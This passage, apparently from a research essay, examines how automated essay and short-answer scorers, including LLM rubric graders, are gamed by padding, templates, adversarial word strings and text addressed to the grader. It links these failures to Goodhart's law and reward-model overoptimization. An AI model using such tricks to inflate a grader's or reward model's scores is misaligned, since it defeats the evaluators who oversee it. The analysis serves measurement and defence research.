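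Parekh and colleagues, much of the same team, found in 2020 that 31% of an essay's words were enough on average to bring SkipFlow's score within one point of the original, while the memory network needed about 51%. A one-point margin is strict on a 60-point scale but very loose on the 0-to-3 scale that some of these prompts use.

A student could not use targeted deletion to game the scorer, because choosing the right words to delete requires access to the model's internal calculations. Deleting a similar number of words at random lowered the memory network's scores by about 20%. Targeted deletion still shows that the scores depend on a minority of the words and very little on how the writer connects them.

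Reordering the sentences had a similar effect. Scores changed by 10% for SkipFlow and by 2 to 3% for the other two scorers, and about half of the changed scores went up. Singla and colleagues conclude that the networks had in effect become word counters, much like Page's program of the 1960s.

Two experienced raters examined 50 of the edited essays. They agreed that every essay with deleted or reordered text should score lower, often because they could no longer understand it. For essays with swapped synonyms, they recommended a lower score in 78% of cases.

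### Three words that change a score

To test for oversensitivity, Singla and colleagues searched for short strings of words that would raise or lower the score of any essay. Their program began with "the the the" and repeatedly replaced each word with the one that moved the scores furthest in the desired direction. Adding "loyalty gratitude friendship" raised every SkipFlow score on one prompt, by an average of half the scale. On another prompt, adding "grandkids auditory auditory" lowered 97% of the scores, by an average of 30% of the scale.

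These are among the best results, and the summary figure of about 99% of essays is misleading. On a prompt that asked for short answers about a text, adding three words raised all of SkipFlow's scores. On a prompt with stories of about 650 words, adding three words raised only 43% of scores, and adding twenty raised 67%. We would expect this if each word had less influence in a longer essay.

About 80% of the strings also worked on prompts other than the one the program used to find them. Finding a string requires access to the scorer, but any candidate can then memorise it, which Singla and colleagues compare to using a cheat code. The two raters thought the added words should have lowered the scores slightly.

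Many of the effective words were rare in the training essays, and the networks had learned that they happened to appear mostly in essays with one particular score. Some were archaic or foreign, such as "tallet" and "bibliotheque". The researchers also found that the scorers gave negative weight to BABEL words like "legerdemain" and "propinquity" and positive weight to common words like "celebration". They take this as evidence against Perelman's claim that machines reward obscure vocabulary. The finding suggests that these networks, unlike e-rater, had no general preference for rare words, but particular rare words could still raise a score. In the toolkit's tests, whole BABEL essays did very well with two of the four networks.

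Singla and colleagues built detectors for both problems. One looks for words with unusually large contributions and identified essays with added strings about 94% of the time. None of those strings had appeared in its training data, which made the test harder than the one ETS gave its BABEL detector. The other uses a language model to measure how predictable the text is. On one prompt, it flagged every shuffled essay, every BABEL essay and 82.5% of essays with swapped synonyms, while passing 99% of normal essays. Like ETS's advisory, these detectors don't change the underlying scorer.

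### Padding and repetition with a language model

Unlike these neural scorers, a large language model can score from a rubric alone. In *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2024) argue that developers need more evidence before trusting such scores than they would for a program like e-rater. A developer can read e-rater's features and weights and estimate how much another hundred words would change a score. Nobody can read a language model's billions of parameters that way, so measuring the effect of a hundred extra words requires adding them and scoring the essay again.

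Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, did this for a scoring system at their employer, the testing company Acuity Insights. The test presents a situation, such as two friends clashing over how to run a group project, and asks what the student would do. The scoring system resembles a rubric grader. Models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series identify features of the answer that show skills like collaboration, and a conventional regression fitted to human ratings combines those features into a score from 1 to 5.

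The researchers edited 545 answers and scored them again. The table gives the effect as Cohen's *d*, which is roughly the average change divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

| Edit | Average length in words | Average score | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 3.11 | |
| Whole answer repeated | 107 | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| Sentence added to name the skill being tested | 62 | 3.09 | −0.01 |
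| Summary of the situation added | 96 | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| Stock sentence about being respectful added | 66 | 3.28 | 0.16 |
| Reworded for a reader in about grade 5 | 47 | 3.00 | −0.09 |
| Reworded for a reader in about grade 13 | 49 | 3.22 | 0.10 |
| Answer matched to another question on the same skill | 54 | 2.38 | −0.62 |
| Answer matched to a question on a different skill | 54 | 1.69 | −1.33 |

Repetition, the most successful trick against e-rater in 2001, lowered scores here. Summarising the situation made answers 77% longer but had no effect on scores. A plausible reason is that the models score particular behaviours, and proposing the same meeting twice to settle the dispute does not add another behaviour.

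Repetition still raised scores on at least one other scorer, however. Ravindran and Choi (2025) tested the same edit in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM-based AES*, and Walsh and Ivan report that it raised scores by an average of 0.93 points on a scale from 1 to 6. Walsh and Ivan describe the scorer as transformer-based, meaning that it uses the same general kind of neural network as BERT and GPT. If it was trained to predict scores directly from human-scored essays, it may have learned the link between length and score, as earlier programs did. How developers use a language model seems to matter at least as much as whether they use one.

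### Tricks that still earn some credit

Adding the stock sentence in the table, "I would approach the situation in a respectful, non-confrontational, and non-judgmental manner," raised the average score by 0.17 points. Candidates memorise phrases like this for these tests. The sentence describes a desirable behaviour, so a small gain isn't clearly an error. But the sentence fits almost any situation, so adding it shows no judgment about the one in the question. The standard deviation of scores also fell from 1.17 to 1.02, which suggests that weak answers gained more than strong ones.

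Answers to the wrong question kept more credit than the researchers imply when they write that the system penalised off-topic answers appropriately. On a scale with a minimum score of 1, the original answers averaged 3.11, while answers to another question about the same skill averaged 2.38. The misplaced answers therefore kept about 65% of the points above the minimum, and only 13% of them received the minimum score. A student who memorised one good answer about collaboration could apparently earn much of the same credit by reusing it on other collaboration questions.

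Wording made a small difference to the scores, even though the test is not supposed to measure writing. The two reworded versions in the table are almost equally long, and the one with longer words and sentences scored 0.22 points higher. A language model did the rewording and may have changed the content slightly, so the real effect of style could be smaller or larger. Spelling hardly mattered. The researchers replaced, deleted or inserted characters at random, and scores dropped noticeably only when they altered about 35% of the characters.

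Acuity's system was designed to ignore writing quality. Impressive prose may have more effect on a grader that has to judge style as well as content. Karjus and colleagues cite evaluations in which language models tended to reward surface fluency over deeper reasoning in academic writing. They also cite evidence that small changes to a grader's instructions can shift its scores substantially, so a result from one set of instructions may not hold for another. Text addressed to the grader, such as a request for full marks, can also raise scores.

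### Guessing in medical short answers

Short factual answers leave less room for padding, but a candidate who doesn't know the answer can still write something that looks like one. Ding, Riordan and colleagues (2020) showed in *Don't take “nswvtnvakgxpm” for an answer* that a short-answer scorer could accept even a random string of letters as correct.

In *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems*, Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested more realistic guesses on ACTA, a program for scoring medical exams. A typical question describes a patient with tingling fingers and increasingly weak legs and asks for the diagnosis, which is Guillain-Barré syndrome. ACTA compares each new answer with answers that people have already marked. If the most similar one is close enough, ACTA copies its mark. On real answers, it is almost as accurate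 as a human rater.

The researchers generated three kinds of gaming answer for 71 questions: words taken from the patient description, a summary of the case written by ChatGPT, and a list of the correct answer with plausible wrong ones. The exam's rules count such a list as incorrect. Because these are new answers built to imitate a strategy, the relevant figure is the share that ACTA wrongly accepted.

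| Gaming answer | ACTA before retraining | ACTA retrained on all three kinds | ACTA retrained on the other two kinds | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words from the case | 6.1% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 11% |
| Summary of the case | 18.9% | 3.6% | 4.0% | 3% |
| Correct and wrong answers together | 43.5% | 4.1% | 6.7% | 1% |

Before retraining, a summary of the case succeeded about as often as a blind guess on a five-option multiple-choice question. Listing several answers worked far more often, presumably because the list contains the correct answer and so resembles it closely. This strategy requires some knowledge, since the candidate has to think of the right diagnosis to include it.

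Retraining on examples of all three strategies reduced every rate to about 4% or less, with no real loss of accuracy on ordinary answers. However, the test examples came from the same generators as the training examples, as with ETS's BABEL detector. The fourth column better indicates how ACTA would handle a new trick, because the researchers left one strategy out of training and then tested it. Training only on copied words and summaries cut the success rate of multiple answers from 43.5% to 6.7%, but training only on summaries and multiple answers did not reduce the success rate of words copied from the case.

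For comparison, the researchers asked GPT-4 to score the answers, giving it only the question and the answer. It accepted only 1% of the multiple answers. It accepted 11% of the answers with words copied from the case, but the sample was only 100 answers, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 19%. Copying words from the question had also raised scores on all three programs that Higgins and Heilman tested. GPT-4 accepted about 6% of the wrong answers from real students. It dates from 2023, and newer models may do better.

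### Combined edits and unexpected ones

Most of these studies change one thing at a time, but a candidate can do several things at once, and JZ's results showed that the difference can be large. Walsh and Ivan tested only one stock sentence and suggest studying several together. An answer with ten such sentences might score higher than an answer with one, or it might look so formulaic that its score falls.

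Testing every combination of edits soon requires many scoring runs. Seven settings for one edit, five for another and six for a third give 210 versions of each answer. The ETS patent therefore suggests using the scores to guide the search. For instance, if four copies of an answer score lower than three copies, the program can skip five, six and seven. Candidates with access to repeated practice scores could search in much the same way. Researchers who use controlled edits to inspect a training reward also have to deal with the large number of combinations.

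An edited essay also stays fairly close to the original, so a small effect on its score is little evidence of how the scorer handles text further from ordinary writing. E-rater, for example, gave high scores to BABEL essays.

Finally, researchers usually have to think of an edit before they can test it. The three-word strings are an exception because a program found them by automatic search. A person would probably have tried long words or extra paragraphs, and would be unlikely to have guessed that "loyalty gratitude friendship" was worth half the scale.

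## Gaming and coaching in real examinations

Controlled edits measure how a scorer reacts to padding or memorised phrases. It is harder to find out whether candidates write that way when a university place depends on the result, because they have reason to hide it. The best-known evidence came incidentally from ETS researchers who were checking whether e-rater scored different groups of candidates the way human raters did.

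### Gaps between human and machine scores

In *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays*, Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2012) compared scores from e-rater and human raters by gender, ethnicity and country. According to the summary in Wendler and Bridgeman, they sampled about 3,000 GRE essays on issue prompts and another 3,000 on argument prompts. For most groups, the two average scores were almost identical.

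Essays from mainland China were the main exception. On the issue task, human raters gave them an average of 3.29 and e-rater gave them 3.74, a gap of 0.45 points, or 0.60 standard deviations (*d*). Perelman describes this as over half a point, apparently mistaking *d* for points. The gap was smaller on the argument task. On that task, e-rater scored African American candidates lower than human raters did, with an average of 3.1 compared with 3.3.

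Ramineni and Williamson's *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans* (2018) looked for the causes of these differences. Wendler and Bridgeman's collection gives figures from an earlier version of this work, based on essays that candidates wrote between July 2009 and February 2010. The table shows the results for the issue task. A positive gap means e-rater gave the higher score.

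| Group | Essays | Human average | E-rater average | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 4,005 | 2.96 | 3.41 | +0.68 |
| India | 7,887 | 2.99 | 3.06 | +0.09 |
| Korea | 1,008 | 2.81 | 2.84 | +0.02 |
| Japan | 303 | 3.18 | 3.16 | −0.02 |
| Taiwan | 672 | 2.76 | 2.73 | −0.06 |
| White | 56,058 | 4.00 | 3.97 | −0.04 |
| African American | 6,263 | 3.53 | 3.46 | −0.09 |
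| Hispanic | 5,401 | 3.72 | 3.68 | −0.05 |
| Asian (by ethnicity) | 8,746 | 3.50 | 3.59 | +0.09 |

The gap for mainland China was again 0.45 points. On the TOEFL, it was smaller but in the same direction (*d* = 0.25), according to TOEFL Resources, a test-prep teacher's blog.

ETS scales e-rater's scores to have the same overall average as the human scores, so if the program overscores some candidates, it has to underscore others. The 4,005 essays from mainland China gained about 1,800 points in total, and the 56,058 essays by white candidates lost roughly 1,700. Other groups' gains and losses also count toward the total, and the white candidates' average loss of 0.03 points per essay is trivial for any one person. But when coaching raises some candidates' machine scores, the scaling lowers the scores of those who wrote their essays without it.

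A gap between human and machine scores doesn't show which is wrong. For African American students, some outside evidence suggests the machine scores are wrong. Perelman cites research in which Criterion, the ETS classroom service, predicted course grades accurately for every group except African Americans. Perelman's *Automated Essay Scoring and NAPLAN* cites another study in which a placement test scored by IntelliMetric predicted lower course grades for African American and Hispanic students than they went on to earn.

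Perelman's explanation is that African American English often forms verbs differently from standard English, and that e-rater detects non-standard verb forms much more reliably than other errors. This is plausible, but Perelman doesn't test it, and it doesn't easily explain why the gap was 0.09 standard deviations on the issue task and up to 0.18 on the argument task. Non-standard verb forms should lower a writer's score by about the same amount on both tasks.

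Newer scorers may differ from human raters in other ways. The Hechinger Report describes an ETS test in which GPT-4o scored argumentative essays by American pupils almost a point lower than human raters did on a six-point scale. When a scorer is this severe, a low score for one group does not show bias against that group, so researchers have to check whether the scorer is harsher on some groups than on others.

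### Memorised text or missed errors?

Bridgeman and colleagues suggested that the gap for mainland China came from coaching schools, which have students memorise large chunks of general, grammatical text. A human rater may notice that such text is slightly off topic and give it a low score, while e-rater rewards its correctness and structure. They thought the cause was cultural because the gap did not appear in Taiwan, where people speak the same language. They also thought generic text would be harder to fit into an argument essay, which would explain the smaller gap on that task.

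Perelman offers a rival explanation. Mandarin has no articles, so its speakers often leave out "a" and "the" in English, and e-rater misses more than half of these errors. Human raters notice them and lower the score.

The figures for other countries count against this explanation. Candidates in Taiwan got lower human scores than those in mainland China, so they were presumably no better at English articles, yet e-rater gave them slightly lower scores than the human raters did. Japanese and Korean have no articles either, and e-rater's scores for essays from Japan and Korea were very close to the human scores. Missed errors may add to the gap, but they can't be the main reason for it.

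E-rater detected more errors in grammar, usage and mechanics in the essays from mainland China than in the average essay. But these essays were also longer and had higher values for organization and vocabulary, and these strengths outweighed the errors in e-rater's weighted sum.

ETS then asked five expert raters to rescore 403 of the essays on which e-rater and the human raters had disagreed most, including 90 issue essays from mainland China. The experts' comments suggested that e-rater was too lenient on language errors, gave too much credit for length and occasionally undervalued content. The comments also showed that the raters applied conditional rules, which e-rater's formula doesn't have. For example, a rater might give no more than a 3 to an essay with no ideas of its own, however good its vocabulary.

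The coaching explanation also has a weak point. In a passage of Ramineni and Williamson's report that TOEFL Resources quotes, the raters found memorised text in the Chinese essays particularly often on the argument task. Bridgeman and colleagues expected the opposite, so the gap was smaller where memorised text was more common. Perhaps memorised text helped less there because the argument essays were only about three paragraphs long and the candidates' own contributions were poor. Coaching is still the better explanation, but nobody has shown how much of the 0.45 points it accounts for.

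### Shell text

ETS researchers call a memorised all-purpose framework *shell text* or shell language. The raters in Ramineni and Williamson's study recognised it by its generic statements, by paragraphs that all opened with the same sentence pattern, and by a loss of coherence once the memorised sentences ended. They did not regard it as cheating. They said "they are trained to be neutral to the use of shell text" and to score the ideas beyond it. Some thought certain candidates used it cleverly to organise a good essay. E-rater was not trained to be neutral in this way, and the report concludes that it may have been overscoring essays with a lot of shell text.

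Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues (2013), in *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy*, tested whether shell language had affected the scores that GRE candidates received. They built a program to detect shell language, ran it on more than 200,000 essays, and checked its judgments against those of two scoring experts. They then had new raters rescore a selection of essays. They found no sign that shell language had affected the original scores, although the new raters were stricter overall.

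This result provides little evidence about e-rater, because at the time ETS used the program only to check a human rater and based every reported GRE score on human judgment alone. It does suggest that the raters' training worked.

When candidates wrote the Chinese essays in the table, a high e-rater score could not directly raise their results, so their coaches had little reason to target e-rater, at least for the GRE. The coaches were more likely helping students finish in time or impress a human reader, and the memorised passages happened to have the features that e-rater counts.

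Coaching of this kind is also older than modern machine scoring. Perelman cites a 1983 account of placement essays at Brooklyn College, where readers found a batch that used the same connecting words, "however", "accordingly" and "therefore", in the same order in paragraph after paragraph. The readers recognized the coaching at once, but a program that counts connecting words as a sign of coherence would have given the essays higher scores for it.

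### Templates written for the machine

The Pearson Test of English gives clearer evidence of coaching aimed at a scoring program. Samant and colleagues found that candidates moved to new templates each time Pearson updated its detector, and that their online advisers talked openly about the algorithm. One template opens by describing "a colossal upsurge" in the number of people who believe something, followed by a gap for the topic. It then adds a "myriad of concerns", a "most preponderant" argument and several sentences on prosperity and excellence that fit almost any subject. The candidate fills in a few gaps and gets rare words, transitions and nearly error-free grammar without composing any of them.

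Nobody knows exactly how common templated language is, partly because people disagree about what counts. The two raters who judged 4,000 responses for Pearson agreed on 77% of them, but 59% agreement would be expected by chance, given how often they found templated language. Both found it in 60% of the responses, and at least one found it in 83%. Samant and colleagues do not explain how Pearson chose the responses, so neither percentage is an estimate for all candidates.

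TOEFL Resources describes how a tutor can make a TOEFL essay template that is hard to trace. The student learns five or six opening sentences, such as "To begin with, ________ can improve our career prospects", that between them fit most questions. The student also memorises a general remark about careers or health to follow each one. If the student uses the template in both body paragraphs, 15 to 20% of the essay is memorised text in perfect English.

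ETS has software that looks for text closely resembling another candidate's essay. It can catch a template from a popular website, but not sentences a tutor writes separately for each client, because no other candidate's essay contains them. According to the blog, ETS also licensed e-rater to KMF, a Chinese test-preparation site that sells cheap access to it. Students there can revise an essay and watch the score change, whereas the 27 writers in the 2001 study had only a description of the program.

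### What different scoring arrangements let through

How much a candidate gains from a template depends on how the examination uses the machine score. Before the GRE programme adopted e-rater, ETS compared several arrangements and found gaps that it considered too large for candidates from mainland China and African American candidates. It therefore used e-rater only as a check, and a second person read any essay on which the human and machine scores differed by more than half a point. ETS chose half a point because no group's final scores then showed too large a gap. Ramineni and Williamson report that this arrangement prevented any adverse effect on candidates' scores.

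The protection cost money. ETS expected 41% of issue essays and 47% of argument essays to need a second human rater anyway.

It also reduced accuracy slightly, by one measure. For 5,950 people who had taken the GRE writing test twice, ETS used the scores from one sitting to predict the total from the other, which was based on at least four human ratings. The table shows how often the prediction came within half a point.

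| Scoring of each essay | Within half a point |
|---|---|
| One human rater | 72.9% |
| One human rater, checked by e-rater | 75.5% |
| Two human raters | 76.6% |
| One human rater averaged with e-rater | 77.7% |

Averaging did best, which helps explain why a testing company would want to count the machine score. But a candidate who recites the same template at both sittings is also very consistent, and this test can't distinguish such recitation from writing ability.

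The older TOEFL rules, as TOEFL Resources quotes them, were more permissive than the GRE's. One human rater and e-rater each scored the essay from 0 to 5, and the two scores were averaged. A second human rater read the essay only if the scores were at least 1.5 points apart, and ETS then discarded a score only if it was more than 1.5 points from the others. Suppose a template essay deserves a 3 and every human rater gives it one. If e-rater gives it a 4, the average is 3.5 and no second human reads it. If e-rater gives it a 4.5, a second human reads it and also gives it a 3, but the 4.5 is exactly 1.5 points away and still counts. The three scores also average 3.5, so the candidate gains half a point despite the extra reading.

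In ETS's trials for the GRE, a combination of advisories, e-rater's warnings about unusual essays, caught 96% of the issue essays and 93% of the argument essays that human raters had scored 0, while sending only about 1% and 3% of all essays to a second human rater. Those are good results for blank, irrelevant or unreadable answers, but they don't cover template essays that people score 3 and e-rater scores 4. Bridgeman and colleagues made the same point about memorised text, which is not far enough off the topic to earn a 0.

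ETS also had to loosen the advisory that flagged essays of more than 800 words as too long for e-rater. Most of the flagged essays had between 800 and 1,000 words, and many were excellent. Of the argument essays in that range, 74% had the top score of 6. ETS raised the limit to 1,000 words, which was reasonable because good essays were being flagged needlessly. But the change also made it easier to pad essays, since the old limit would have stopped most of Perelman's top-scoring nonsense essays.

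### The rules in 2026

The machine score has counted for more on the GRE since ETS did this research. It was only a check in 2012, but by early 2020 it was averaged with the human score. ETS's current official page, *Understanding Your GRE General Test Scores*, gives no rule for combining the two scores. Ramineni and Williamson's finding that candidates' scores were unaffected applies only to the use of the machine score as a check. If the gap for mainland China were still 0.45 points, averaging would raise that group's results by about 0.2 points, minus any correction by a second rater. ETS has changed e-rater since then, and Perelman has asked without success whether the gaps remain.

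Since September 2023 the GRE has had one essay instead of two, so a second essay no longer dilutes an inflated score. ETS kept the issue task, on which the gap was wider. But ETS now has trained analysts check all essays with its similarity software, and content experts review them too.

The TOEFL has gone further, and people now score only some of the responses. TOEFL Resources notes that a person and a program traditionally both scored every response. *TOEFL iBT Technical Manual* (Manna, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists automated scoring and score reports within 72 hours among the requirements for the version introduced in January 2026. In a passage quoted by TOEFL Resources (2025), the manual explains that human raters step in where the automated scoring "lacks confidence or encounters difficulty". A notice from Sabancı University, *2026 TOEFL iBT*, tells students that both people and an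 AI engine evaluate their writing, which is true of the test as a whole but not of every response.

The tasks have also changed, and candidates now write an email and a post for an online discussion. These may be harder to answer with a general template than the old opinion essay was, though coaches will presumably write new templates.

The hybrid system that the Texas Education Agency described in 2024 for its state tests works in much the same way.

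Sending people the essays an engine is unsure about is a poor defence against gaming, although it is a sensible use of their time. An engine typically has low confidence when an essay falls between two score levels or looks unlike its training examples. A good template is designed to look like a high-scoring essay, so the engine may be most confident about the responses a person ought to read. Under the GRE's check, by contrast, a person read every essay regardless of the machine's confidence.

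### School tests

Australia considered having a program mark the writing test in NAPLAN, the national assessment for pupils in years 3, 5, 7 and 9, but decided against it. The program would have worked either alone or alongside a human marker. The testing authority supported the plan with a 2015 evaluation, which Perelman criticized in *Automated Essay Scoring and NAPLAN*.

The evaluation used a single persuasive prompt and a convenience sample of pupils. It also included the false claim that every program in the 2012 Hewlett demonstration had agreed with human raters more closely than the raters agreed with each other. In that demonstration, MetaMetrics' Lexile, one of the four programs in the Australian study, matched the official score on 47% of the essays in set 4, while the two human raters agreed on 76%.

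Perelman's more important objection is to the purpose of the plan. NAPLAN markers give ten separate scores, including ones for ideas, audience and persuasive devices. In 2010, senior staff of ETS and Pearson wrote that their own programs were not good at assessing the logic of an argument. A program could still produce all ten scores, but several would be guesses based on the pupil's general fluency.

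Australia's education ministers shelved the plan for machine marking in early 2018. Perelman had predicted that it would lead teachers to encourage wordy essays full of obscure vocabulary. People continued to mark the test, so there was no chance to check his prediction.

There are a few documented cases of American pupils gaming a scoring program, mostly in everyday coursework. In the best known, in 2020, pupils learning from home found that they could get full marks from Edgenuity, an online teaching platform, by typing lists of keywords instead of answers. These were short answers, so the trick was similar to adding words from the question, which had fooled all three of the scorers that Higgins and Heilman tested. Like Zachary VanDerwerker with his eight identical paragraphs, the pupils saw their scores at once and could try things until something worked. The platform could mark an answer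 before any teacher read it, though a teacher who did read it would have noticed the trick.

### Gaming that nobody sees

All of these cases became public because a person read the essay or someone told others about the gaming. The pupils on Edgenuity told adults, and VanDerwerker's mother was already a critic of Virginia's tests. A candidate who quietly gains half a point with a private template looks like a slightly better writer in the records.

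Group averages can reveal gaming that isn't visible in individual cases, but they give only a rough picture of it. The gap of 0.45 points for mainland China could mean that every candidate gained 0.45 points, or that 45% gained a full point and the rest gained nothing. Averages also hide gaming by a small share of candidates. If 2% of a group gained a full point by gaming, the group's average would rise by 0.02, which is less than the harmless-looking gap for India in the table.

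Average scores can hide even widespread gaming. Suppose all candidates learn to pad their essays and ETS then refits e-rater to new human scores. The fitting procedure makes e-rater's average match the human average again, so the padding no longer shows up as inflation. But anyone who writes a short, plain essay is now below average on length and gets a lower score than before.

Comparisons of this kind also need human scores, and a programme that relies on its engine collects fewer of them. If people read only the responses for which the engine's confidence is low, there are no human scores to check it against on the rest. Pearson's detection rates are also limited, because a fall in the rate does not by itself show whether templates have become rarer or only harder to recognise.

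The obvious remedy is to have people score a random sample of essays without seeing the machine's scores. If 2% of candidates were gaming the engine, a sample of 500 would contain about ten of their essays, enough to notice the problem but not to measure it well. An ETS document quoted by TOEFL Resources mentions that human raters review a sample of machine-scored responses, but doesn't say how ETS chooses the sample or whether the raters see the machine's score first.

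## Why high agreement and easy gaming can both be true

E-rater agreed with human raters about as well as those raters agreed with each other, and it also gave its top score to nonsense. Both can be true because the findings come from different collections of texts. Agreement studies average over the essays that people happened to write, and people write different essays when they try to game the scorer.

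### What an average leaves out

Let S(x) be the score a program gives to a text *x*, H(x) the score a human rater gives it, and p(x) the share of texts like *x* in the sample. The mean squared difference between the two sets of scores, on which quadratic weighted kappa depends, is

D = Σ p(x) × [S(x) − H(x)]²

Texts that nobody in the sample wrote have p(x) = 0 and add nothing to *D*, however wrong their scores would be. Rare texts add very little. If *D* is 0.5, the program could score as many as 2% of the essays five points too high, provided it matched the human rater exactly on the rest (.02 × 5² = 0.5).

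Someone who wants a high score looks for kinds of text that the program scores highly and writes those. The program stays the same, but the mix of texts it scores changes. If the original sample contained none of the kind of text people now write, low disagreement with human raters on that sample doesn't guarantee low disagreement on the new mix.

Each feature can predict quality without causing it. Length predicts quality in a timed test partly because writers with more to say write more. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example: long answers tend to be better only because informative answers tend to be long. If a grader has learned to reward length, choosing answers by its scores produces longer answers that are no better. Even if e-rater's weights describe the training essays accurately, one can use them to predict that a longer essay is probably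 better, but not that adding a paragraph would improve it.

### One nonsense essay in 1,000

An example with realistic numbers shows how little a rare failure affects agreement. Suppose a human rater's scores and a program's scores both have the mean of 3.67 and standard deviation of 1.31 from Attali and Burstein's data, and that *D* is 0.5. Kappa can be written in terms of the means *μ* and standard deviations *σ* of the two sets of scores:

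κ = 1 − D / [σ_H² + σ_S² + (μ_H − μ_S)²]

This gives 1 − 0.5/(1.31² + 1.31²) = .854, about the same as the best pair of human raters in the 2012 demonstration.

Now suppose one essay in every 1,000 is nonsense that the program scores 6 and human raters score 1. *D* rises to .999 × 0.5 + .001 × 25 = 0.5245. The nonsense essays also slightly widen the spread of both sets of scores, which raises the denominator from 3.43 to 3.44. Kappa falls only to .848.

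| Share of nonsense essays | *D* | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | .854 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.52 | .848 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.75 | .789 |
| 1 in 10 | 2.95 | .340 |

Nobody would notice a drop of .006, because kappa would vary by more than that from one sample of 1,000 essays to the next. A study of 500 essays would have a 61% chance of containing no nonsense essays. But a writer who submits only nonsense essays gets a 6 every time, which is five points too high.

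### Validity depends on who is writing

Before e-rater came into use, test theorists had explained why agreement isn't enough to establish validity. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick (1995), who worked at ETS, argued that validity is a property of what a score means, not of the test itself. Scores depend on the respondents and the setting as well as the questions, so researchers have to keep checking whether a score means the same thing for other people in other settings. He also wrote that a simple correlation with some criterion could by no means establish validity.

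On this view, a 5 from e-rater can be good evidence of writing ability when a candidate has tried to answer the question, but poor evidence when they have recited a template.

Messick describes two threats to validity. In *construct underrepresentation*, a test leaves out important parts of the quality it is supposed to measure. In *construct-irrelevant variance*, scores also depend on things other than that quality. One form of this is "construct-irrelevant easiness", where some people can do well for reasons unrelated to the quality being tested. Messick's example is a reading test with a passage that some candidates already know.

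Writers who game e-rater usually leave out the reasoning and earn credit for long paragraphs and rare words instead. Overlooking missing reasoning and rewarding these features does little harm to e-rater's agreement with human raters on essays written in good faith, because people who write fluently and at length also tend to reason better.

It isn't always obvious what counts as irrelevant. Messick notes that skill in communicating mathematical ideas could distort a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of a broader mathematical ability. Memorised phrases can also be hard to classify, because learning some standard ways to organise an essay is part of learning to write. The GRE raters who thought certain candidates used shell text cleverly were making this distinction.

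Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, treats validation as the evaluation of an argument. The developer states each step from a candidate's response to the proposed use of the score, then checks whether evidence supports it. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer on this approach, describes the main steps. In the *scoring* step, the developer assumes that the score captures the key aspects of the performance. *Generalization* extends the result to the rest of the test's subject matter, and *extrapolation* extends it to real life.

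For e-rater, agreement with human raters supports the scoring step, the correlation between two essays by the same student supports generalization, and correlations with coursework support extrapolation. The scoring step also assumes that the writer tried to answer the question. Agreement studies can't test this assumption if nearly all of their essays come from writers who did try.

Kane's approach also applies to rubric graders. Developers have to validate each use of the scores, so evidence that a grader can compare finished models doesn't show that its scores will work as a training reward.

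### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart described a related problem in monetary policy. Central banks had set targets for the money supply because it seemed to have a stable relationship with the rest of the economy, but the relationship then broke down. In *goodharts law* (2018), a repost of his own account, he recalls that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. In a paper for a 1975 conference in Sydney, later reprinted as *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), he offered, as a humorous aside, the law that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" when people try to use it for control.

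The more familiar version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'*, an article about the auditing of British universities.

Goodhart's law does not explain why the relationship between a measure and its goal breaks down. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, all of which have parallels in essay scoring.

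In the *regressional* form, a score combines quality with random error, so the highest scores tend to include errors in the writer's favour. In the *extremal* form, selecting for high scores leads to texts outside the range where scores tracked quality, such as BABEL's essays, whose vocabulary values did not overlap with those of real essays. In the *causal* form, someone changes the score without changing the quality, as a student does by repeating a paragraph. In the *adversarial* form, people with their own aims exploit the measure, as coaching companies do.

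Manheim and Garrabrant note that these forms often occur together, but they call for different remedies. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the regressional form as the easiest to deal with, because one can allow for the expected error. In the kappa example, the correlation between human and machine scores is also .854, so the best prediction of the human score for an essay with a machine score of 6 is 3.67 + .854 × (6 − 3.67) = 5.66. This correction is sensible for ordinary essays but useless for a nonsense essay that human raters give a 1.

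### Choosing the best of many responses

High scores become less trustworthy when they are used to select responses, even if nobody games the grader. Suppose a model writes 100 responses to a question and a developer keeps the one with the highest score. Response quality and the grader's error are independent and normally distributed. Quality has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the error has a variance of 0.25.

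The score is the sum of quality and error, so it has a variance of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 1.118. The highest of 100 values from a normal curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score averages 2.51 × 1.118 = 2.80. Quality accounts for 1/1.25, or 80%, of the variance in scores and, on average, the same share of the winning score. That average of 2.80 is therefore made up of 2.24 from quality and 0.56 from error.

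Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, derive a more general formula for quality's share of a very high score:

quality's share = (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

Here *a* is the variance of quality, *b* the variance of the error and *c* the covariance between them. With *a* = 1, *b* = 0.25 and *c* = 0, the share is again 80%.

The winning score overstates the response's quality, but the response is still much better than average. The correlation between score and quality falls from .89 among all responses to about .53 among the top 1%, because the top scores are close together. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this a "benign" Goodhart effect, since quality keeps rising with stronger selection while the correlation approaches zero.

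The result is different if the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that very large errors are much more common than a normal curve would allow. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if these errors are also independent of quality and their tail is sufficiently heavier than that of quality, selecting ever higher scores eventually brings no gain in average quality. An extremely high score then almost certainly results from an extreme error.

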